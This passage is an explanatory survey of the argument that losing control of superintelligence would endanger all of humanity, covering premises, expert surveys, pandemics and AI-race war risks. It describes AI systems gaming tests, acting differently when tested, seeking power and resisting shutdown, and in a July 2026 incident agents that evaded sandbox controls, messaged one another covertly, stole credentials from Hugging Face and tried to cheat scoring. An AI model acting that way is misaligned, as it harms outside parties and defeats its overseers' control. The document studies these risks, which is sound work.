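# Advanced AI as a risk to all of humanity: the arguments and what they imply for cooperation

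## What it means to call advanced AI a risk to all of humanity

A number of AI researchers, philosophers and scholars of international relations argue that the gravest danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would fall on everyone, no matter who built the system. Most of them fear an AI that is far more intelligent than people, has goals nobody meant it to have, and can no longer be stopped. On this view, a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot would be in as much danger as the engineers who trained the system, and the country that built it would be no safer than its rivals.

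Companies and governments usually worry about dangers that mainly affect particular groups. A company fears lawsuits and bankruptcy, while a government fears falling behind a rival or an attack on its power grid. AI may make these dangers worse. But if the worst danger from advanced AI threatens everyone, that affects the questions of who may decide to build it, who should gain from it, and whether hostile governments have a reason to work together. How much it affects them depends on the exact claim, and people use "shared risk" to mean rather different things.

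### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing and planning, at least as well as highly competent humans. Definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans and notes that a few researchers think it has already arrived. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, still calls AGI hypothetical.

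Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, because it was good at only one thing. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect. No superintelligence exists yet, but there is always frontier AI, because the term means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

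Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and it may learn something other than what they had in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which the reward was a poor stand-in for the real goal. Feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

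The definition mentions developers and users, but not humanity. A system that faithfully carries out the wishes of a would-be dictator is aligned in this sense, but that would do little to protect anyone else.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. Its definition covers both AI systems that actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them and the slower case in which people passively cede control. Bengio and colleagues describe the passive case as over-reliance on AI for important decisions.

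Some writers use "loss of control" more loosely, for events far short of catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scheme that grades cases by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" scores low on both. An AI agent that copies itself onto a university's servers and stays there over a weekend might count as one. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can end it, while "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Only strict loss of control could harm everyone, and even a strict case need not.

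An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and intensity, meaning how badly they would affect each person. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be "endurable" or "terminal". Existential risks are both global and terminal, which means they would kill their victims or permanently cripple their prospects. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either, though he added that "endurable" did not mean acceptable.

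Bostrom calls a bad outcome a risk whenever people must give it some probability on the evidence they have, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but by his definition it was a risk at the time. Taken literally, this definition covers almost anything, so the argument about AI needs a probability high enough to act on. Still, someone who calls AI a risk to all of humanity is not predicting a disaster, or even calling one likely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it does not.

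### Three claims inside "shared risk"

People who call the risk from advanced AI shared may mean that the harm could reach everyone, including those who had no part in building the system. They may instead mean that many different actors could cause the harm, or that everyone has an interest in preventing it. These claims often appear together, but each can be true without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

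If the worry about the atmosphere had been correct, the atomic test would have endangered everyone on Earth, but only one project in the world could have caused the disaster. A large asteroid could also endanger everyone, without anyone being responsible.

By contrast, a great many groups can commit ordinary cybercrime, such as breaking into a hospital's computers and locking its files. The number of possible culprits makes the problem hard to police, but any one attack still harms only the hospital, its patients and the people near them.

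Governments can share an interest in preventing a disaster even if it would not strike their own cities. Bostrom gives a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an example of a disaster that is not an existential risk, because it could destroy the cities it struck without permanently thwarting humanity's potential. Only those two governments could start such a war, but nearly every other government would want to prevent it, out of concern for the victims or for its own trade and security.

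Exposure to the same risk doesn't guarantee a common interest in preventing it. Moderate global warming, which Bostrom lists among the global but endurable risks, affects every country, but a cold country might expect longer growing seasons and so care less about stopping it. But no country would benefit from human extinction, so even enemies have a common interest in preventing it. Rendall and colleagues therefore write that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI".

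Calling advanced AI a risk to all of humanity is a claim about an outcome. Two governments can both dread an uncontrolled superintelligence and still disagree about how likely it is, or about what they would give up to avoid it. One of them may prefer that risk to defeat. Countries can also want the danger removed but hope that others will make the sacrifices. Bostrom pointed out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country and none can be excluded, and that markets may therefore supply too little of it.

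In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) stresses that destructive chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of control to rogue AIs are all global risks. They are global in different ways, though. Chaos from weak actors is alarming largely because so many people could cause it. A concentration of power requires only a few actors, and those who expect to hold the power have no obvious interest in preventing it. Loss of control best fits all three senses distinguished above.

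### Four cases

The table sorts four possible events by who would be harmed, and sets the other two questions beside that one.

| Event | Who would suffer | Who could cause it | Who would want to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits ruin a chatbot company | Its owners, staff and customers | Mainly the company, by its own conduct | The company, though its competitors may gain |
| A cyberattack cuts off one region's electricity | People and businesses in the region | Many criminal groups and governments | The region and its partners, but not the attacker |
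| A rival state gains a military lead through AI | The state that falls behind, and its allies | The few states able to compete | The state that falls behind; the leader wants the opposite |
| A superintelligence escapes everyone's control | Potentially everyone, its builders included | Any developer able to build one | Nearly everyone, its builders included |

Bankruptcy ends the chatbot company but barely affects the rest of the world. Whatever the company did to its users to provoke the lawsuits is a separate harm, which may also be serious. The case also shows why familiar remedies work for familiar risks. Courts can make a company pay, other companies learn from the example, and the law improves case by case. Bostrom argued that this kind of trial and error is useless against existential risks, because nobody gets to learn from the first error.

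The regional cyberattack could involve the most advanced AI in the world and still not be a risk to humanity. Hospitals would lose power and people could die, but the region would have outside help and could rebuild. Whether an event belongs in the last row depends on how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can recover from it, and how advanced the technology is does not determine either.

People most often confuse a rival's military lead with a danger to humanity, perhaps because officials discuss both in terms of survival. Rendall and colleagues distinguish the two, arguing that racing to build superintelligence exposes a country to three dangers: its rival may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The first is a relative loss, because at most one side can win and a Chinese lead would please Beijing for the same reasons it alarms Washington. That gives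 the two countries little common interest in preventing it. If a lead brought on nuclear war or allowed one state to rule the world permanently, we would have to reconsider whether the loss was only relative.

In the last row, the builders are among the victims. Bostrom imagined someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. To solve it, the superintelligence turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The story involves no malice or enemy, and it would end the same way whatever the programmers' nationality.

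The argument that losing control of AI threatens all of humanity rests on two assumptions: that the system is powerful enough to act everywhere, and that its goals conflict with human survival. Neither follows from the fact that nobody controls the system. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge a suggestion that a superintelligence might come to hold the values people would embrace if they were impartial and fully rational. They reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings converge on moral truths, and that a system could recognise such truths without acting on them. Anyone making the argument has to settle this disagreement, which is why the table includes the word "potentially".

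### From Bostrom's early papers to the 2023 statement

Bostrom had set out most of the idea by the early 2000s. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways humanity might go extinct, called existential risks "a menace for everybody", and denied that respect for national sovereignty could excuse failing to act against them. In his paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he explained why the designers' choices would matter to people far away. The first superintelligence might have no rival and be able to thwart any attempt to interfere with its main goal, so a mistake in setting that goal could be impossible to correct. He warned that well-meaning programmers might mistakenly build a machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories, or that designers might deliberately build a system to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

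He thought that superintelligence would probably be built eventually anyway, and that it could help protect humanity from other dangers, above all weapons built with nanotechnology. The overall risk therefore seemed lowest to him if people built it as soon as possible, with great care. Someone can thus accept that a technology endangers everyone and still want to develop it quickly, if they think waiting is more dangerous.

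Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) paid more attention to the people building AI. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, the section on collaboration argues that several projects close to success might each sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, and that collaboration could slow the work down and leave more room for precautions. The earlier papers had traced the danger mostly to a designer's error or selfishness, but here it could also come from competition between designers who all knew they should be more careful. The book also proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

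The idea reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls on the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several professors at Chinese universities also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

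The sentence presupposes that AI poses some risk of extinction, and is a judgement about how much attention that risk deserves. Of the three senses of "shared", it clearly implies shared exposure, since extinction would kill everyone. The phrase "global priority" also suggests a common interest. The sentence does not cover the third sense, which is how many actors could cause the disaster.

The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no probability or date. It does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who feared a rogue machine. It names only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk, and it proposes no policy, such as a moratorium, a treaty or a regulator. Some of these omissions were surely necessary to get so many people to agree. The Center also had modest aims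 for the statement, which were to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

Readers have sometimes credited the signatories with stronger claims than the one they signed, and the press release made that easy. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size, but the signatories called only for comparable priority. The press release also quotes Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, as saying that reducing the risk "will require global action". The signatories did not sign that further claim about what governments have to do together.

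## Why loss of control over a superintelligence would reach every country

The claim that a runaway superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had no part in building it, rests on five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may conflict with ours.
3. Most goals would give it reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
4. It could get its way even if people resisted.
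5. Nothing would confine the result to the country that built it.

Someone who accepts every premise except the last should still fear superintelligence, but as a national disaster, like a burst dam, that would not endanger other countries.

### Premise 1: people can build a superintelligence

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that there is no scientific reason to think human brains are the upper limit of intelligence, and that computers already beat people at many specialised tasks. He also considers it irrelevant whether machines have "true" intelligence, since the danger depends on what a system can do.

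Nobody knows when it might happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel predicted when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. AI at that level would be roughly AGI, and superintelligence would come after it.

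Accounts of how AI might become superintelligent usually involve AI doing AI research. Bengio argues that an AI as good as the best human researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, working without rest. Those copies could design a better AI, which would do still better research, and superintelligence might follow within months. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

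In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth that the hypothesis requires is implausible. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from rapid growth, citing a 1960 model that implied the human population would become infinite by 2026.

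The chip example also partly supports the case for rapid acceleration, because progress continued only as long as the industry could add researchers, and copying an AI would add them far faster than universities can. But research also needs computing power and time to run experiments, which copies do not supply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that friction usually turns accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of work on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a few generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

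In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord models such a loop as a series of generations, each of which takes some time and adds something to the AI's ability. In this model, ability becomes infinite within a finite time (a singularity) if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If every generation took at least a month, there could be no singularity, however large the gains. But there could be one even if the gains kept shrinking, for example if the nth generation took 1/n^1.01 years and added 1/n units of ability.

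The argument about shared danger requires only that machines become far better than people at nearly everything, not that their abilities become infinite, which no real system's will. Growth that follows an S-shaped curve could level off well above human ability. Thorstad's objection does more to weaken the case that such machines will arrive suddenly. If they arrived slowly, people would have more chances to notice dangerous systems and correct them.

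*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which some AI researchers were asked about the intelligence explosion argument. They were divided, and the median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of matching them at every task was only 10%, rising to 60% within thirty years.

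### Premise 2: its goals may conflict with ours

Like the agent that went to the coin's old spot, a system may behave well in training without having learned the goal its developers intended. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good test results may reveal little about how they behave afterwards.

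A very intelligent machine would probably understand what people meant. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), observes that developers find it increasingly easy to build systems that know what people want, but harder to make sure the systems care. Bengio explains the difficulty using a system that has a goal and a set of safety rules, written in ordinary language and therefore approximate. There is no problem when the system can easily achieve the goal within any reasonable reading of the rules. When it can't, it has an incentive to search for a reading that permits what it needs to do, as a company's lawyers search a tax code.

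In a 2023 review of the evidence for this part of the argument, Rose Hadshar found strong empirical support for specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Most of the cases were minor, such as cheating at a video game, which is very different from having a lasting goal that threatens human survival.

However, as Bostrom's story of the giant calculator illustrates, a superintelligence could come into conflict with us without being hostile. Its goals must therefore allow for our survival as well as be free of malice, and nobody yet has a reliable way to guarantee that.

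### Premise 3: most goals give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown

A machine built to cure malaria and one built to prove theorems would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. Different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to goals. A system whose top goal is X will resist being given goal Y, because the change would make X less likely. He meant this partly as reassurance, since it implies that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it also implies that an unfriendly one would resist correction. Bengio describes a less obvious route to self-preservation, in which a system seizes control of the mechanism that rewards it and then has to survive to keep that control. He also thinks that a few people might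 deliberately give an AI a drive for self-preservation because they would welcome machine rule.

But an AI system with a reason to seek power might still not do so. It might have modest aims, achieve them more easily through cooperation than conflict, or have learned in training to accept shutdown. Hadshar found the theoretical case for power-seeking strong, but in 2023 she could find no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. That year, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043. The researchers rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait whose median estimate was below 50%.

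This premise therefore rests mainly on theory, although the events of summer 2026, described below, have added some evidence. The theory describes tendencies, and it gives much more reason to expect power-seeking from a capable system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period than from one that answers a single question and stops.

### Premise 4: it could succeed against human resistance

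Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence would foresee attempts to shut it down and prevent them by copying itself elsewhere, breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuading people to leave it running. On persuasion, they cite a 2026 study, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The best time to stop such a system would be before it became superintelligent, but a system with bad goals would have a strong incentive to hide them until then. People and the AI might each want to strike first, because people would fear losing control and the AI would expect them to shut it down.

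James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can "constructively define something [superintelligence] that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Fearon's challenge. If we can't describe what a superintelligence would do, we can't show that it would win. Supporters of the premise mostly rely on comparisons instead, such as small children trying to control an adult, or the peoples of the Americas facing European invaders with far better technology. Intelligence also helps less with physical obstacles, and Fearon argues that some tasks, such as finding and destroying another country's nuclear forces, may remain hard for any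 intelligence because the defender can take countermeasures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, while institutions slowly learn to use it. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that a clever system has only as much of it as people give it. Whether or not a system is aligned, organisations can limit what it can access, monitor it and maintain fail-safes, as they do with other unreliable machinery. A system would also have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones.

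These precautions are sensible and may suffice if capabilities grow gradually. But they assume that the danger begins with deployment and that the restrictions hold. Both assumptions failed on a small scale at OpenAI in July 2026, with a model the company had never released. Competition between companies and between states also gives developers a reason to loosen restrictions.

### Premise 5: nothing would confine the result to one country

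An AI system is software, and Bostrom noted that copying one costs almost nothing as long as there is hardware to run the copy. Rendall and colleagues compare an escaped superintelligence to a computer virus that spreads through the internet. The government of the country where it began could switch off every computer on its own territory and still have no power over copies abroad. Some foreign governments might even welcome a copy. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines a rogue system sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promising to help them dominate the world.

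The need for hardware is a serious limitation. An ordinary computer virus can run on a laptop, but the most capable AI systems need many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Brundage points out that few companies make these chips and that outsiders can see large clusters being built. Governments might therefore find the copies and disconnect them.

But they would have to do it together. Brundage also notes that one country may operate a data centre on another's soil, and a single government that refused to help, or wanted the system for itself, could leave the superintelligence with computers to run on. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any search much harder. Once a superintelligence has copied itself abroad, no country can fix the problem alone,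 including the one that caused it.

A superintelligence that controlled only the United States would also soon have to reach abroad for supplies. It would need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, and no country makes everything that goes into an advanced chip. American companies design most of these chips but depend on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on equipment from the Netherlands.

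This dependence might protect people for a while, because somebody would have to run the power stations and factories. Bengio worries that it would not last. He writes that once AI systems could do physical work through robots, a self-preserving system would in theory have "a clear incentive to get rid of humanity", so that nobody could switch it off.

People depend on many of the same networks. A country with no AI industry still buys fuel, medicine and fertiliser through foreign banks, ports and software. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents identified information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to most AI risks, and money and information constantly cross borders. A superintelligence that took over or wrecked the payment system would affect a Kenyan farmer through the price of fertiliser long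 before any machine came near the farm. Such damage could kill a great many people, but countries could eventually rebuild if the system then stopped or somebody stopped it.

Competition for resources could make the loss permanent. Energy, land and raw materials are spread across the Earth, and a system whose goal is always better served by having more of them has no reason to stop at a national border. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine expands beyond the Earth into space. Long before that point, such a system could use so much land, water or energy that the Earth could no longer support us, even in countries that had banned AI.

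Distant countries would not be safe even if a superintelligence's goal required few resources, although such a goal would be less alarming. A system pursuing even a modest task would have reason to stop anyone able to interrupt it, including foreign governments with missiles or skilled hackers and foreign laboratories that might build a rival superintelligence. Countries too weak to threaten the system would still be exposed because they have land and materials it could use.

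Other AI systems might be able to stop a rogue one. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, many companies and governments will probably have very capable AI of their own. A machine cleverer than any person might still be unable to defeat thousands of nearly as clever systems that remained under human control. Those systems could watch its behaviour, repair the weaknesses it tried to exploit and hunt for its copies.

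That hope depends on how far ahead the rogue system is. If Thorstad is right that progress is gradual, it would face near-equals and might have to compromise. A system that had pulled far ahead would have little need to compromise because, as Bengio points out, bargaining works only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

Containment by other AI also depends on the defending systems staying aligned. Systems trained by similar methods may share the same faults, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that an aligned system would necessarily remain aligned while competing with powerful misaligned ones. Containment by other AI is still the best reason to question this premise, because it does not require people to outwit a superintelligence. But a country without advanced AI would have to rely on someone else's systems, so its safety would again depend on decisions made abroad.

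### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI systems far short of superintelligence harmed an organisation that had no part in running them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company was testing several models' ability to break into software, under controls meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on those models got around the controls. Without any person telling them to, they entered parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world.

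The agents took a limited amount of private data, and passwords and similar credentials. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not learn that its own test was responsible until four days later.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, which it was running with reduced safeguards. The test was extremely hard, and its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another and began to divide up the work.

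Three investigators from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the messages and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common motive was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat without failing the test. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the break-in did not improve their results.

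Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to the kind of example that Hadshar could not find in 2023, because the agents sought power over computer systems as a means to something else. However, the evidence suggests that the agents were not trying to preserve themselves. According to Greenblatt, agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues that deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the rest.

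The episode is also relevant to the hope that AI systems would restrain one another. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. One agent hesitated because it recognised that it should not cause unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects that other models, including ones anybody can download, will soon have similar abilities. But the incident is weak evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs after an alert flagged them. The incident didn't test whether a system could keep operating while governments were determined to stop it, or whether it would try to. It does show that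 a developer's AI can harm outsiders even when it isn't superintelligent and nobody involved is malicious.

### How the premises combine

An argument that depends on five uncertain premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for this risk into six steps, all to happen by 2070, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results.

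| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, acts and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power | 40% |
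| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. For people far from the developer, the important step is the one about humanity as a whole. Carlsmith used "enormous damage" to mean roughly a trillion dollars' worth, and he thought people would probably still keep or regain control after that.

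Multiplying probabilities can mislead, however, because few people give any step 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the answer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) summarises another complaint, that readers often treat the case for AI catastrophe as a single story when there are many separate paths to it. Carlsmith's figure covers only one of those paths. Even so, a 5% chance of permanent catastrophe would be a very large risk, and his critics would have to lower it a great deal to make it negligible.

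### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known evidence of expert opinion is an autumn 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Some of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period they named.

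| Cause or period named | Answers | Mean | Median | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the probability at 10% or more. Many of the same people were also hopeful. Of those who judged the overall effects of human-level AI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

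Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together, yet respondents gave it the higher estimates. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

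Only 15% of the invited researchers took the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions presupposed existential risk. Of those who responded, 55% thought that misunderstandings of AI research explained people's concerns about future AI risks to a large extent or almost entirely.

AI researchers are also not necessarily experts on this argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The 2023 figures show that the fear was common at the time among people who build AI, but they are weak evidence about whether the argument's premises are true.

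More recent estimates have not settled the disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a finding that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible, while others considered it likely. A University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024 found that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025).

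The experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But catastrophes included events causing a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are far less severe than human extinction.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. These forecasts include wars and deliberate misuse, so the chance of such a catastrophe from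 loss of control alone must be smaller. They leave out any outcome in which people survive but permanently lose their power to decide what happens.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards before one killed a tenth of humanity.

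## Wars, weapons and seizures of power: which other AI dangers are global

AI that does exactly what someone tells it to do could also kill people on a vast scale or take away their freedom. Three dangers of this kind might reach every continent: a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, a war between great powers competing over AI, and the use of an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else. They differ in who would suffer first, who might escape, and whether anyone would benefit.

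### An AI-assisted pandemic

A virus that spreads easily between people could reach most of the world from a single release, and AI could help someone design or make one. Terrorist groups have mostly lacked the scientists and laboratories that state weapons programmes have. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage argues that a capable AI could substitute for much of that expertise, even for one person working alone. The AI would not have to be superintelligent, or even the best of its time. He expects "good enough" models to become available well before effective safeguards do.

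James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks that if everyone had this ability, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would use it. He worries somewhat less about governments, because they have to fear retaliation and may be unable to stop their own people from falling ill. AI might help someone design a pathogen that harms only certain populations, but he suspects human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make this hard.

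Knowing how to make a pathogen is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Fearon notes that terrorists have had serious difficulty manufacturing biological weapons in quantity and delivering them, and that large operations are easier to detect. A contagious disease is much easier to deliver, but he cites a 2025 review that found experts divided over whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen. AI may also speed up the search for vaccines.

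Covid-19 gives some idea of how the harm might be distributed. *For the Good of the Globe* estimates that it was associated with around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places would best withstand various global catastrophes, reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere. Places whose governments tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal in 2020 and 2021, while other places had 166.5 more.

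A well-run island might escape the worst of a pandemic, at least for a while, but it would still need medicine, fuel and spare parts from harder-hit countries. Jehn and colleagues also consider a pandemic so deadly that workers everywhere stop going to work, which could bring down electricity grids and hurt places the virus never reached.

Hardly anyone would gain from a pandemic. A government that had secretly prepared a vaccine might hope to, but the virus could evolve to evade it. The interest in preventing a pandemic is therefore almost as widely shared as the interest in preventing loss of control of AI, and far more people might be able to cause a pandemic. It is less clearly an existential risk than loss of control, because remote communities could survive a disease that killed most of humanity.

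### How a race over AI could lead to war

Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to one another so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Rendall and colleagues fear that a weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI because it was losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They add that an AI race could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which has vital chip factories.

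A state might also start a preventive war, attacking deliberately because it expected to be much weaker if it waited. Whether this makes sense depends heavily on how fast the state is losing ground. For example, a government might value everything at stake in a conflict at 100. It has an even chance of winning a war today, would keep nothing if it lost, and expects the fighting to do it 30 worth of damage either way, so attacking is worth 20 on average. It does better to wait and negotiate if its rival's progress will reduce its share from 50 now to 45 next year, but attacking looks better if the rival is months away from a superintelligence that will leave it with nothing.

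*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a rival might not believe the stronger state's promise not to abuse its position. It considers a case in which the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it had the advantage. Penalties that deter it now, such as a damaged reputation, might not deter a country that no longer needed anybody's cooperation. Leaders also change, so even a sincere promise might not last.

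But the rival would probably be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes reassurance easier. If the government in the example gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would estimate a one-in-eight chance of losing everything. Waiting would then be worth about 44, compared with the 20 it could expect from war.

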